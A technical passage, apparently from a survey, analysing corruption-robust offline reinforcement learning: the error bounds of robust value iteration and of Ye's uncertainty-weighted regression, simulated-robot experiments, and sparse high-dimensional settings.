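where Δ_i is the change in target i. At most εn of these changes differ from zero and none exceeds H, so the average has length at most εH. Multiplying by Σ_ν⁻¹ stretches it by at most 1/ξ, which gives Hε/ξ. In the published version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary least squares already meets both conditions if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Unbounded rewards call for something more robust, since one extreme value can ruin an ordinary average.

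The prediction guarantee holds under poor coverage because it weights each error by how often the data contain the state-action pair. In a table, its left-hand side is the sum over all cells of ν(s, a) times the squared error in that cell. Suppose values lie between 0 and H and the adversary uses its whole budget on a cell that makes up a share ν of the data. If ν is larger than ε, a fraction ε/ν of the cell's records is false and the error is about Hε/ν. The cell contributes ν(Hε/ν)² = H²ε²/ν, which is less than H²ε. If ν is smaller than ε, the adversary can rewrite the entire cell, but the error cannot exceed H, so the contribution is at most νH², which is also less than H²ε. The worst case is ν = ε, where the contribution reaches H²ε. A cell that the clean data never contain contributes nothing, however wrong its estimate is. The weight guarantee counts an error in an unseen direction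 in full, so its bound has to be divided by ξ.

Tran and colleagues argue that the sampling term in the prediction guarantee, γ² · poly(d)/n, hides a constant that grows without limit as the smallest eigenvalue goes to zero, and that the best possible rate without such a constant is 1/√n. The faster rate holds in a table, because a cell with share ν has about νn records and a squared error of about γ²/(νn). Weighted by its share, the cell contributes about γ²/n whether it is common or rare. The objection matters more for general features, where the slower rate would make the suboptimality gap approach its final level at the rate N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/2). The objection does not change the error that remains because of corruption.

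Routines with guarantees of this kind exist, but only for data that meet some condition. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) proves that some condition is necessary. In its example, each record has two features that are nearly always equal, and the outcome equals one of them. The features differ in only a fraction η of records, and the adversary can hide which feature sets the outcome by altering about half that many. One feature is very large in the records where the two differ, so guessing the wrong feature leaves an error that does not shrink as η goes to zero.

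Klivans and colleagues assume hypercontractivity, which requires E[(x · v)⁴] ≤ C² (E[(x · v)²])² for every direction v, so rare, extreme values cannot account for most of the variation in any direction. Gaussian features satisfy this condition. Stretching or squeezing the features does not affect it, so the resulting bound on prediction error does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue.

This condition is restrictive for tables with rare cells. A cell with share ν forces C² to be at least 1/ν, and the theorem holds only when corruption is below a constant times 1/C², which is at most a constant times ν. It therefore gives no bound when the adversary could rewrite the whole cell. The missing bound doesn't matter if rewards are bounded, because plain averages are then good enough.

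Klivans and colleagues bound the extra squared error at order √ε. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, improve this to ε^(2−4/k), where k is the highest moment that the condition controls. They also prove that no method can do better if the noise may depend on the features. In offline learning the noise usually depends on them, because some treatments have less predictable results than others. With k = 4 the rate is ε, which is the rate Zhang and colleagues assume.

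These routines run in polynomial time, which can still be slow. *Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues, 2020) gives a routine whose running time grows almost in proportion to the dataset's size, if no direction has much less variance than the others. The bound on this time also contains a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion at ε = 0.01.

### When the data cover everything

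With uniform coverage, R-LSVI needs no bonus, so Γ_h = 0. The bound on the gap follows from the Bellman error, the difference between Q̂_h and the Bellman operator applied to V̂_{h+1}. With unlimited data, the argument has four steps.

1. The targets have noise of at most σ + H. The reward contributes σ, and V̂_{h+1}(s′), which lies between 0 and H, contributes at most H/2.
2. By the weight guarantee, ŵ_h differs from w_h* by at most order (σ + H)ε/ξ, where w_h* is the vector that reproduces the Bellman operator exactly.
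3. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the Bellman error for any state and action is no larger than that. Clipping cannot increase it, because the correct value lies within the same limits.
4. The gap is at most the sum of the Bellman errors along two paths of H steps, one for the learned policy and one for the optimal policy. It is therefore at most 2H times the largest Bellman error, or of order (σ + H)Hε/ξ.

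Zhang and colleagues state the remaining error as (σ + H)H²ε/ξ, which has one more factor of H than (σ + H)Hε/ξ. The extra factor appears if the bound assumes at every step that all εN false records are in that step's subset of N/H records, where they would make up a fraction Hε. But each false record is in only one subset, so the Bellman errors of all the steps still sum to order (σ + H)Hε/ξ. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extends the algorithm to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Its bound for uniform coverage has the smaller power of H.

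Both expressions contain the ratio ε/ξ. In a table whose rarest cell has share ξ, this is the fraction of that cell's records that the adversary can falsify. Once ε exceeds ξ, the adversary can falsify all of them, and the data no longer contain reliable information about the cell. In a linear MDP, the same happens along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. The bound then exceeds H, the most that any policy can lose, so it guarantees nothing.

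For long episodes, a much smaller share of false records makes the bound vacuous. With H = 10, ξ = 0.05 and little reward noise, (σ + H)Hε/ξ reaches 10 when only 0.5 per cent of the records are false. The version with H² reaches it at 0.05 per cent. These figures omit the theorem's constants, which could lower the thresholds further.

The learner does not need ε or ξ here because neither appears in the algorithm when the bonus is zero. Ordinary least squares with bounded rewards does not need ε either, but the routine of Klivans and colleagues takes the fraction of false records as input.

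Once N exceeds 1/ε² times some polynomial in d and H, the sampling error falls below the corruption error, and cleaning the records helps more than collecting new ones. The factor 1/ε² is 10,000 at ε = 1 per cent and a million at ε = 0.1 per cent.

### When the data cover only some policies

Under partial coverage ξ may be zero, which makes the weight guarantee useless. The prediction guarantee still holds, but it bounds an average over the data, while the algorithm has to compare individual actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert the average into a separate bound for each state-action pair, and use that as the bonus. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

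Γ_h(s, a) = [ sampling terms + (σ + H + 2H√d) · √ε ] · √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ).

The sampling terms vanish as N grows. Up to a constant, Λ_h is the average of φφᵀ over D_h plus (ε + λ) times the identity matrix, where λ is of order dH/N.

To derive this, let e = ŵ_h − w_h* be the error in the weights. With unlimited data, the prediction guarantee bounds eᵀΣ_νe by order (σ + H)²ε. The learner cannot compute Σ_ν, because false records may contain false features. But altering a fraction ε of the records changes the average of φφᵀ by at most ε in any direction. So the matrix M = Σ_ν + (2ε + λ)I is, with high probability, at least as large as Λ_h in every direction. Replacing Σ_ν by M raises the bound on the error by about 2ε‖e‖². This is of order H²dε, since w_h* can have length H√d, and it explains the term 2H√d · √ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

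|φ · e| ≤ √(eᵀMe) · √(φᵀM⁻¹φ),

and the right-hand side is at most the bonus.

Ignoring constants, factors of d and sampling terms, the bonus in the tabular case is H√(ε/ν). Subtracting it undoes the attack on the two-dose clinic, which raised the rare dose's average to 0.93 over 15 records. With ε = 0.01, the rare dose's corruption bonus is 0.82, which leaves 0.11. The usual dose has an average of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.10, which leaves 0.50, so the learner keeps the usual dose. The ordinary penalties for scarce data, 0.38 for the rare dose and 0.05 for the usual one, widen the gap.

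The next step is the lemma about pessimistic value iteration that Jin, Yang and Wang proved for comparison with the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues extend it to any comparison policy π̃. If the bonus is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, then

SubOpt(π̂, π̃) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π̃[ Γ_h(s, a) ].

The proof carries over because the learned policy always takes the action with the largest Q̂_h, so no comparison policy, optimal or not, can choose an action with a higher Q̂_h. The bound therefore holds for every policy simultaneously, including the best one with a finite κ, and the algorithm does not require information about which policies the data cover.

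The last step is to average √(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ) over the path of π̃. In a table, the square of this quantity is about 1/ν(s, a), and its average under π̃ is the sum over all cells of d^π̃(s, a)/ν(s, a). Each of the d ratios is at most κ, so the sum is at most dκ and the average of the square root is at most √(dκ). This bound is often loose, because a policy that always gives the same dose in the same state uses only one cell per state, and the ratios for all other cells are zero.

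With unlimited data, the remaining error is thus of order

((σ + H)H + H²√d) · √(dκε),

which is H²d√(κε) when σ is no larger than H. One factor of H counts the steps and the other reflects the size of the values. One factor of √d comes from averaging over the cells and the other from the possible length of w_h*. Poor coverage matters only through √κ, so raising κ from 1 to 100 multiplies the error by ten.

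The bonus contains ε, and under partial coverage every algorithm needs some information about ε. A moderate overestimate does little harm, since setting ε four times too high only doubles the corruption part of the bonus. A more serious limitation is that this kind of bonus fails when there are more features than records.

The theorem holds for any regression routine that meets the conditions. R-LSVI can also be a component of larger methods, as it is in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024).

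### Where the square root comes from

An error of order √ε falls slowly as the data become cleaner. Reducing the share of false records from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent divides ε by 100 but √ε only by ten. The choice of bonus is part of the reason. Lykouris and colleagues had earlier used a different one for online learners:

- **Linear bonus (Lykouris and colleagues):** Hε · √(φᵀΛ⁻²φ), which is Hε/ν in a table.
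- **Square-root bonus (Zhang and colleagues):** H√ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is H√(ε/ν) in a table.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 1, they compare as follows:

| Pair's share of the data, ν | Linear bonus | Square-root bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

If a pair has 5 per cent of the data, an adversary who controls 1 per cent can falsify one in five of its records and shift the average by 0.20. The linear bonus equals this shift, while the square-root bonus is more than twice as large. The square-root bonus is larger because the prediction guarantee has to allow a total squared error of H²ε, and the bonus protects each pair as if all of that error might be there. The adversary can cause that much error in a pair with ν = ε, but not in one with a larger share of the data. Below ν = ε the linear bonus is larger, but this makes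 little difference in a table, since a bonus of H already reduces any value to zero.

In the tabular case, the linear bonus also gives a better guarantee than the theorem. Its average over the path of π̃ is at most the sum of d^π̃(s, a) · Hε/ν(s, a) over all cells, which is at most Hdκε. Cells in which the adversary could falsify most of the records need a bonus of at most H, and π̃ visits each of them with probability of order κε at most, so they do not change the order of the sum. By the lemma, the gap is then of order H²dκε. Because this is linear in ε, partial coverage does not force a loss of order √ε, at least for tables.

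This argument fails in a linear MDP. In the tabular case, each record belongs to a single cell, so a rare cell receives a very large bonus, but a policy with small κ rarely visits it. With general features, every record can have a small component along a direction that the data barely cover. The linear bonus magnifies this component at almost every state-action pair, even for the policy that collected the data, whose κ is 1.

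Zhang and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with a million records, three dimensions, ε = 0.01 and H = 1. They drew the feature vectors from a truncated Gaussian whose covariance had eigenvalues 1, 1 and λ_min. They averaged each bonus over 1,000 test vectors from the same distribution and compared the average with the largest shift an adversary could cause through bounded changes to rewards and next states. When coverage was good, the linear bonus was close to this largest shift and the square-root bonus was well above it. As λ_min fell towards zero, the linear bonus grew rapidly, while the largest shift and the square-root bonus stayed bounded.

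A typical vector has a component of about √λ_min along the weak direction. The linear bonus turns this into 1/√λ_min, which grows tenfold with every hundredfold drop in λ_min, while the square-root bonus turns it into 1 whatever λ_min is. The small regularisation term in Λ limits the linear bonus only to HNε/λ, which is 10,000 in the simulation, where λ = 1, and rises with the number of records. With a bonus that large, clipping would set the value of nearly every action to zero, and the learner could no longer rank them. The simulation measured only the size of the bonuses and did not train a policy, so it does not show how much either bonus would reduce reward in practice.

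The square-root bonus also helps online. According to Zhang and colleagues, the online algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues tolerates corruption in a fraction T^(−3/4) of T episodes in a linear MDP, and substituting the square-root bonus raises this to T^(−1/2). In a million episodes, the number of corrupted episodes tolerated rises from about 30 to 1,000.

Nika and colleagues find the same √ε in two-player games when the adversary may alter features and only the clean data are guaranteed to have the necessary coverage. They trace it to false features, which distort both the regression and the matrix that measures coverage. With a bonus based on Λ⁻² and the assumption that no feature vector is too short, they recover order ε, but the power of d rises from 3/2 to 3. If the adversary does not alter the features and the corrupted data still have adequate coverage, they obtain order ε without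 that increase.

Both of these order-ε results assume a regression routine whose root-mean-square error is of order ε when the features are clean. No routine can achieve this against an adversary who chooses which records to change. If a cell holds a fraction ε of the records, the adversary can rewrite every outcome in it, which makes the error in that cell of order 1 and the root-mean-square error over the data of order √ε. The assumption is more plausible when false outcomes fall at random, because only about a fraction ε of the outcomes in each cell are then false.

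### The distance from the lower bound

For uniform coverage, the bound matches the lower bound in its dependence on ε, and also on d if ξ is about 1/d. The remaining gap is a factor of H², or H with the tighter argument. For partial coverage, the general bound has one extra power of H and √ε in place of ε. The table gives the value of each expression for H = 10, d = 20, ξ = 1/20, κ = 1 and ε = 0.01 per cent, with σ no larger than H and constants left out.

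| Result | Order | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | dHε | 0.02 |
| Uniform coverage, tighter argument | H²dε | 0.2 |
| Uniform coverage, as Zhang and colleagues state it | H³dε | 2 |
| Partial coverage | H²d√(κε) | 20 |

The partial-coverage bound is uninformative here because no policy can lose more than 10, even though only one record in 10,000 is false and the data match the comparison policy perfectly. The bound falls below H only when ε is less than 1/(κH²d²), which in this example is one record in 40,000. The algorithm may still perform well, but the bound gives a clinic no guarantee that it will.

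The remaining factor of H under uniform coverage comes from the noise in the targets. The upper bound allows for values that vary by as much as H from one patient to the next, and adds up the errors over H steps. In the lower-bound construction, the adversary changes only rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, so the lower bound contains only one factor of H. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to close this gap. For partial coverage, they expect that replacing √ε with ε will require a new bonus, since neither of the two bonuses in their simulation was tight throughout. Ye later obtained a corruption term linear in the cumulative corruption ζ under single-policy coverage by giving less weight to uncertain records.

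## Weighting down uncertain records

Robust value iteration requires linear features and a special regression routine, and under partial coverage its error is of order √ε. Ye and three co-authors replaced the routine with a weighted form of least squares that works for much more general functions. It gives a record less weight if few others resemble it. In their abstract, they claim an error proportional to the corruption when the data cover only one good policy. The claim holds for tables, but for general features the simple form of the bound requires data that cover everything.

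### Measuring the size of the damage

A count of altered records treats a slipped decimal and an invented recovery alike. Cumulative corruption ζ instead measures how far the adversary moves the learner's regression targets. Let B be the true Bellman operator, let B_i be the operator that describes the tampered episode i, and let f be the function that the learner uses to value the next state. Step h of episode i then contributes

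ζ_{i,h} = | (Bf)(s, a) − (B_i f)(s, a) |,

where s and a are the state and action in that record. The cumulative corruption ζ is the sum over all n episodes and H steps. It can also include misspecification, which nobody caused on purpose. Ye scales rewards so that a whole episode earns at most 1, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

Halving all rewards puts the earlier two-visit clinic on this scale. At the last visit, a stable patient then has a value of 0.45 and an unstable one 0.25. Suppose that in one episode the adversary lowers the high dose's chance of stabilising a patient from 0.5 to 0.3. The expected target falls by 0.2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.04, so the step adds 0.04 to ζ. Twenty-five such changes add as much to ζ as one change that moves a target from 1 to 0.

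Ye's adversary also interferes during data collection, whereas Zhang and colleagues let theirs rewrite a finished dataset. Ye's adversary sees the state and the action, then changes the reward and the next state, and the episode continues from the changed state. If a patient would have become stable but the adversary makes them unstable, the doctor goes on to treat an unstable patient. The later records may all differ from what the clinic would otherwise have seen, but they add nothing to ζ because they accurately describe the treatment of an unstable patient.

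This adversary is weaker than the one Zhang and colleagues define, because it cannot see later patients before choosing its changes and cannot falsify the state or action in a record. It therefore could not relabel usual doses as rare ones, which is how the adversary in the two-dose clinic reversed the pessimistic choice.

If the adversary alters a fraction ε of the nH records and moves each target by at most 1, then ζ is at most εnH, so Ye converts between the two measures with ε = ζ/(nH). This conversion does not limit the number of false records, because ζ = 100 could mean 100 invented outcomes or 100,000 outcomes that are each off by 0.001.

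### Why ordinary least squares needs such a large bonus

With a single visit, write z_i for the state and action in record i, and f̄ for the true mean outcome. The recorded outcome is f̄(z_i) + ζ_i + noise. Least squares picks the function f̂ that fits the recorded outcomes best within some class F. Because f̂ fits them at least as well as f̄ does,

Σ (f̂(z_i) − f̄(z_i))² ≤ 2 Σ (f̂(z_i) − f̄(z_i)) · noise_i + 2 Σ (f̂(z_i) − f̄(z_i)) · ζ_i.

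The noise contributes a term of order ln|F|, where |F| is the number of functions in the class, or the number needed to closely approximate an infinite class. Since all values lie between 0 and 1, the corruption contributes at most 2ζ. The square root of the left-hand side, which Ye calls the confidence radius, is therefore of order √(ζ + ln|F|).

An adversary can make the error this large by using its whole budget on an action with about ζ records. The learner does not know whether this has happened, so it needs a radius of √ζ everywhere. For an action with a share ν of the n records, the bonus is the radius times 1/√(nν), or √(ζ/(nν)). With one visit, this equals √(ε/ν), the square-root bonus that Zhang and colleagues use.

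### Dividing by uncertainty

Ye divides each record's squared error by a number σ_i², which is

σ_i² = max(1, u_i/α), with u_i = sup over f, f′ of |f(z_i) − f′(z_i)| / √( λ + Σ_j (f(z_j) − f′(z_j))²/σ_j² ).

Here α and λ are constants that the learner sets. The uncertainty u_i is large when two functions in the class can disagree strongly about record i while agreeing about most of the dataset. With linear features, u_i is at most the usual uncertainty measure √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with each record j's contribution to Λ divided by σ_j². In a table without weights, u_i is about 1/√n, where n is the number of records in the cell.

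Let L be the weighted sum of squared errors. The error at record i is at most u_i √(λ + L), by the definition of u_i. Dividing this by σ_i² leaves at most α √(λ + L), because σ_i² is at least u_i/α. The corruption therefore contributes at most 2αζ √(λ + L), instead of the previous 2ζ. Solving for L gives a confidence radius of order αζ + √(ln|F|). If the learner sets α in proportion to 1/ζ, the radius no longer grows with the corruption.

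Suppose the chance of recovery is w times the dose, and the true w is 1. A thousand patients received a dose of 0.1 and ten received a dose of 1. In ordinary least squares, a record's influence depends on the square of the dose, so the low-dose patients contribute 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and the ten high-dose patients also contribute 10. An adversary who changes all ten high-dose recoveries to failures lowers the estimate of w by 10/20, from 1 to 0.5.

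With α = 0.05 and λ left out, a high-dose record has an uncertainty of 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, so its squared error is divided by about 4.5. The low-dose records have an uncertainty of 0.022, which is below α, so they keep their full weight. Reducing the weight on the ten high-dose records leaves less information about w, so their uncertainty rises to 0.29 and the divisor to 5.7. The same attack then lowers the estimate by only 0.15. However, genuine high-dose records also count for less, and if every record is equally noisy, the standard error of the estimate rises by about 22 per cent.

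The second calculation was necessary because the weights depend on each other. An online learner can avoid this problem by computing each new record's weight from earlier records, as He and colleagues did for linear rewards, but an offline learner has to weight the whole dataset at once. Ye's procedure starts with every σ_i² equal to 1, then repeatedly computes all the uncertainties and updates all the weights until no σ_i² more than doubles in a round. In the example, this takes two rounds.

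The procedure always stops, because σ_i² never falls from one round to the next and cannot exceed the larger of 1 and 1/(α√λ). Stopping early leaves each σ_i² within a factor of two of the value the formula requires, which at most doubles the effect of corruption on the radius.

The weights depend only on states and actions, not outcomes, so the method limits the damage a false record can do without trying to identify which records are false. This assumes that the adversary cannot falsify states and actions. An adversary who could falsify them might invent enough similar records to give them all full weight.

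### The algorithm

Corruption-robust pessimistic value iteration (CR-PEVI) works backwards from the last visit, as robust value iteration does, but estimates the values at each step h differently.

1. Run the weight procedure on the states and actions recorded at step h.
2. Find the function f̂_h in the class that minimises Σ (f(s_i, a_i) − r_i − f_{h+1}(s′_i))²/σ_i², where f_{h+1}(s′) is the value of the best action in s′ at the next step.
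3. Put into a confidence set every function whose weighted squared distance from f̂_h, over the dataset, is at most β_h².
4. Compute a bonus b_h(s, a) with the formula for u_i, but compare only functions in the confidence set. Set f_h to f̂_h − β_h b_h, or to 0 if that is negative.

Unlike robust value iteration, CR-PEVI doesn't split the data across steps, but it needs the function class to be complete, meaning that the Bellman operator maps any function with values between 0 and 1 into the class. Linear MDPs satisfy this automatically, but it is hard to check for a neural network. The proof also assumes that the class of possible bonuses is not too large. Ye notes that practical algorithms rarely use this bonus because it is unstable.

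In a table, all the records in a cell have the same weight, so the weighted average is the ordinary average and the weights affect only the bonus. If a cell has m records at step h and the corruption is spread evenly over the steps, the bonus is, up to constants and logarithms, the larger of 1/√m and ζ/(Hm). The first is the usual penalty for scarce data, and the second is the largest shift the adversary could cause by using that step's whole budget on the cell. A common action is therefore penalized no more than it would be on clean data, whereas the square-root bonus penalized it more.

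### What the bound allows

With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the suboptimality gap is at most

H √( K ln|F| / n ) + Kζ/n,

where K measures coverage. For a linear MDP whose data cover all d directions about equally well, K is of order d and ln|F| of order d². The bound becomes Hd^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n. Without corruption only Hd^(3/2)/√n remains, which is the rate that Jin, Yang and Wang proved for pessimistic value iteration on clean data.

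As long as ζ grows no faster than √n, the corruption term shrinks at least as fast as the clean-data error, so the order of the bound does not change. But if the adversary corrupts a constant fraction ε of the records, ζ = εnH grows in proportion to n and the corruption term stays at dHε. The table shows both cases for d = 20 and H = 10.

| Episodes n | Clean-data error | Corruption term if ζ = √n | Corruption term if ε = 0.01 per cent |
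|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 10 billion | 0.0089 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

A budget of √n is a smaller share of the data as n grows. It equals one fully falsified record in 10,000 in the first row and one in a million in the last row.

These figures are fractions of the maximum reward per episode, because Ye scales the total reward to at most 1. The earlier bounds allow each reward to be as large as 1, so an episode can earn up to H. Dividing all rewards by H, applying Ye's bound, and multiplying the gap by H puts the results on the same scale. If the adversary falsifies only rewards, each false record then adds at most 1/H to ζ, so ζ is at most εn and the gap is of order dHε, which matches Zhang and colleagues' lower bound. If the adversary falsifies next states, a record can add up to 1 to ζ, and the bound rises to dH²ε.

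Ye proves a lower bound of order dζ/n by adapting the construction of Zhang and colleagues, in which the adversary changes only rewards. The upper bound therefore has the right dependence on ζ and d. When the adversary can change transitions, a gap of a factor of H remains between the two bounds if they are stated in terms of the number of false records.

### How much coverage the proof needs

The abstract of Ye's paper states the result "under the assumption of single policy coverage", but the bound that follows contains a second constant, C, which requires much more. Ye calls a dataset well explored if, for any two functions f and f′ in the class,

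E_data[ (f(s, a) − f′(s, a))² ] ≥ C · (largest difference between f and f′)².

This is a form of uniform coverage. In the tabular case, C equals ξ, and with linear features it is also at most of order 1/d. When C is zero, the bound is infinite, even if the data cover the best policy well.

The theorem in the published version of Ye's paper assumes a well-explored dataset. A 2024 revision first gives the bound with K without this assumption, then adds the assumption to replace K with 1/C. The 1/C form yields dζ/n for linear MDPs. Tran and colleagues list Ye's result only under uniform coverage, which is accurate for the 1/C form.

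But if the dataset is well explored, the weights are not needed. Let e be the largest error that ordinary, unweighted least squares makes at step h, and ζ_h the corruption at that step. The corruption contributes at most 2ζ_h e to the sum of squared errors, and good exploration makes that sum at least nCe². So nCe² is at most 2ζ_h e plus the noise, which limits e to order √(ln|F|/(nC)) + ζ_h/(nC). Summing over the steps gives Ye's bound without weights, a bonus, or knowledge of ζ. Ye's proof supports this by showing that every σ_i² equals 1 when ζ is at most H√(nC ln|F|).

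So the weights can only improve the order of the bound when coverage is partial, and there everything depends on K. This coefficient measures how uncertain the data leave the optimal policy's path, but it includes the weights:

K = max over h of E_π*[ sup over f, f′ of n (f(s, a) − f′(s, a))²/σ(s, a)² / ( λ + Σ_i (f(s_i, a_i) − f′(s_i, a_i))²/σ_i² ) ].

In the tabular case, a cell's records have the same weight as the cell, so the weights cancel. K is then at most the sum of d^π*(s, a)/ν(s, a) over all cells, which is at most dκ. The corruption term is of order dκζ/n, so single-policy coverage is enough. On the earlier reward scale this is H²dκε, the same as the linear bonus gives in the tabular case.

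With general features, the weights need not cancel. The records that cover some direction may have much lower weights than the states in which the optimal policy relies on it, so K can be large even when the unweighted coefficient K₁ is small. For linear features, the largest possible weight still bounds K, which is at most of order √(nHK₁/ζ) once ζ is large. But with this bound the corruption term becomes √(HK₁ζ/n), or H√(K₁ε), which has the same √ε dependence as robust value iteration. The theorem therefore gives a linear dependence on ε under single-policy coverage for tabular MDPs, but not for linear MDPs in general.

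CR-PEVI also requires ζ as an input, because ζ determines both α and β. When ζ is unknown, Ye suggests setting α to order 1/√n, by analogy with online results. In the online setting, this choice preserves the clean-data rate for ζ up to order √n. Under partial coverage, some limit of this kind is unavoidable, as in the earlier two-action example.

### UWMSG, the version with neural networks

For experiments, Ye built a simpler algorithm on top of Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), an existing offline method. MSG trains a group of neural networks, called Q-networks, to estimate the value of each action. It then looks for a policy with a high average estimate after subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the networks. The new version, uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG), also divides each record's squared error by σ². To get σ, it multiplies the standard deviation of the networks'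 estimates by a constant μ and limits the result to between 1 and 10. If σ is 1 for every record, UWMSG is the same as MSG.

UWMSG computes its weights from the current networks, whereas the theory repeats the procedure until the weights settle. The networks learn from the recorded outcomes, so their disagreement can reflect false outcomes as well as scarce data, while the theoretical weights don't depend on outcomes. UWMSG also replaces ζ with a constant μ, which Ye chose separately for each task and type of corruption from five values between 0.2 and 1. A clinic with only corrupted records would have no clean test for choosing μ.

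The tests used ten Q-networks and three simulated robots that learn to move: HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. Ye altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the records in each finished dataset, which is closer to the setting of Zhang and colleagues than to Ye's own theory. There were four types of corruption:

- random rewards, drawn from between −30 and 30
- random noise in the next state
- rewards with their sign reversed and their size multiplied by three or five
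- next states shifted so as to lower the value that a previously trained network gave them

The corruption far exceeded what the theory can tolerate without weakening its guarantee. In the HalfCheetah data with random rewards, about 200,000 of roughly a million records were false, while the theory's limit, the square root of the number of records, is about 1,000.

The table gives the average return, meaning the total reward of an episode, over the four types of corruption and ten random seeds.

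| Task | MSG | UWMSG |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,177 | 3,471 |
| Walker2d | 943 | 1,712 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,455 |
| All three | 1,084 | 2,213 |

UWMSG had the higher average in all twelve combinations of task and corruption, and Ye reports an overall improvement of 104 per cent. HalfCheetah accounts for about two thirds of this gain, partly because its returns are on a larger scale. The improvement on the other two tasks together is 53 per cent.

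Results also varied widely from seed to seed. On HalfCheetah with random next states, UWMSG averaged 1,425 (standard deviation 1,660) and MSG averaged 213 (793). On Walker2d with the same corruption, UWMSG averaged 2,279 (706) and MSG averaged 2,123 (822), so ten seeds are too few to tell the methods apart. The comparison also favours UWMSG somewhat, because MSG has no μ to tune.

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) retested both methods with random corruption in 30 per cent of the records, and also corrupted states and actions. The next table averages its results over the same three robots, with scores normalised so that an expert gets about 100.

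| What the corruption changed | MSG | UWMSG |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 20 | 56 |
| Action | 38 | 66 |
| Next state | 7 | 10 |
| State | 2 | 5 |

The weights helped a great deal against false rewards and actions but hardly at all against false states. Ye's theory covers false next states but not false current states. The retest's explanation, that the networks' uncertainty estimates are unstable, is only a guess.

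Overall, UWMSG scored 34 in the retest and MSG 17, while RIQL, which the same paper introduced, scored 60. Under adversarial corruption, UWMSG scored 20, MSG 14 and RIQL 56. In late 2025, *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) used RIQL and its predecessor IQL as the strong baselines to improve on.

### Estimating the transitions instead of the values

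Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, applied the weights to a learner that estimates transition probabilities and uses them to plan. The learner knows the rewards, so the adversary can only tamper with next states. The offline algorithm, CR-PMLE, starts with a set of candidate models of the clinic and scores each by how likely it makes the recorded transitions, again giving uncertain records less weight. It keeps every model whose score is close to the best, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across those models.

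This removes the need for a complete class of value functions. Instead, the true model must be among the candidates, and every candidate's transition probabilities must be within a constant factor of the true ones.

Corruption is also measured differently, as the largest relative change in the probability of any next state for each record. If the adversary lowers a patient's chance of becoming stable from 0.5 to 0.3, the corruption is 0.4. If it raises the chance of a rare complication from 0.001 to 0.01, the corruption is 9, although the expected value changes by at most 0.009. The adversary cannot send a patient to a state that was impossible before. The corruption level C limits the sum of corruption over all episodes at each step, so the total over H steps can reach CH.

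Under uniform coverage, corruption adds an error of order CH/(cn), where c is a coverage constant of order 1/d in the linear case. Ye and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below order C/(cn), so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H. They suspect the gap comes from the coverage constant, because c shrinks in proportion to 1/H in their hardest examples. In the online version of the problem, their upper and lower bounds also match in their dependence on H.

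They also prove a bound without uniform coverage, but this bound, like K, contains the weights. They write that to remove the weights "we need a stronger coverage condition". The difficulty with single-policy coverage therefore also affects learners that don't estimate values.

If C is unknown, the learner can choose a tolerance C̄ and set the weights as if C equaled C̄. Ye and colleagues analyze this for the online case and expect a similar result offline. While the true corruption stays below C̄, the error bound is the same as if it were C̄, so a larger C̄ raises the bound even when the data are clean. Above C̄, the guarantee no longer holds. A tolerance of order √T over T episodes does not change the order of the error bound, as was also true for CR-PEVI. The paper includes no experiments, and for a large set of candidate models the search would take too long to run as written.

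## More features than records

The guarantees for robust value iteration and for Ye's weighted regression are useful only when records outnumber features, usually by a wide margin. But a clinic may have only 2,000 patients and describe each patient and dose with 20,000 numbers, such as gene readings. Ordinary least squares can then typically fit all 2,000 outcomes exactly, including the false ones, with infinitely many different weight vectors. Tran and colleagues make the problem tractable in principle by assuming that only a few features matter, although the learner does not know which. Their proof does not work for value iteration under partial coverage, so they use a method that fixes a policy before evaluating it.

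### Sparse problems and sparse coverage

In a sparse linear MDP, the vectors θ and μ(s′) are zero in every coordinate outside a set S of s features, so rewards and transitions depend only on those features. The Bellman operator preserves this structure, because the vector θ + Σ f(s′)μ(s′) is also zero outside S. Every regression in the backward pass therefore has a sparse solution.

Hao, Duan and colleagues introduced the sparse linear MDP for offline learning from clean data in *Sparse Feature Selection Makes Batch Reinforcement Learning More Sample Efficient* (2020). Their error bound does not depend polynomially on d, but it grows with the ratio of s to the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance over sparse directions. They also proved a lower bound that depends on the same ratio, so their method needs data that cover all sparse directions well.

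Partial coverage needs a new definition here because 2,000 records leave at least 18,000 of the 20,000 directions in feature space without data. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that coverage conditions based on eigenvalues may fail for this reason. Tran and colleagues still define the relative condition number κ using the true distribution of the clean data, but they take the largest ratio only over vectors with at most 2s nonzero entries, because the difference between two vectors with s nonzero entries each can have up to 2s.

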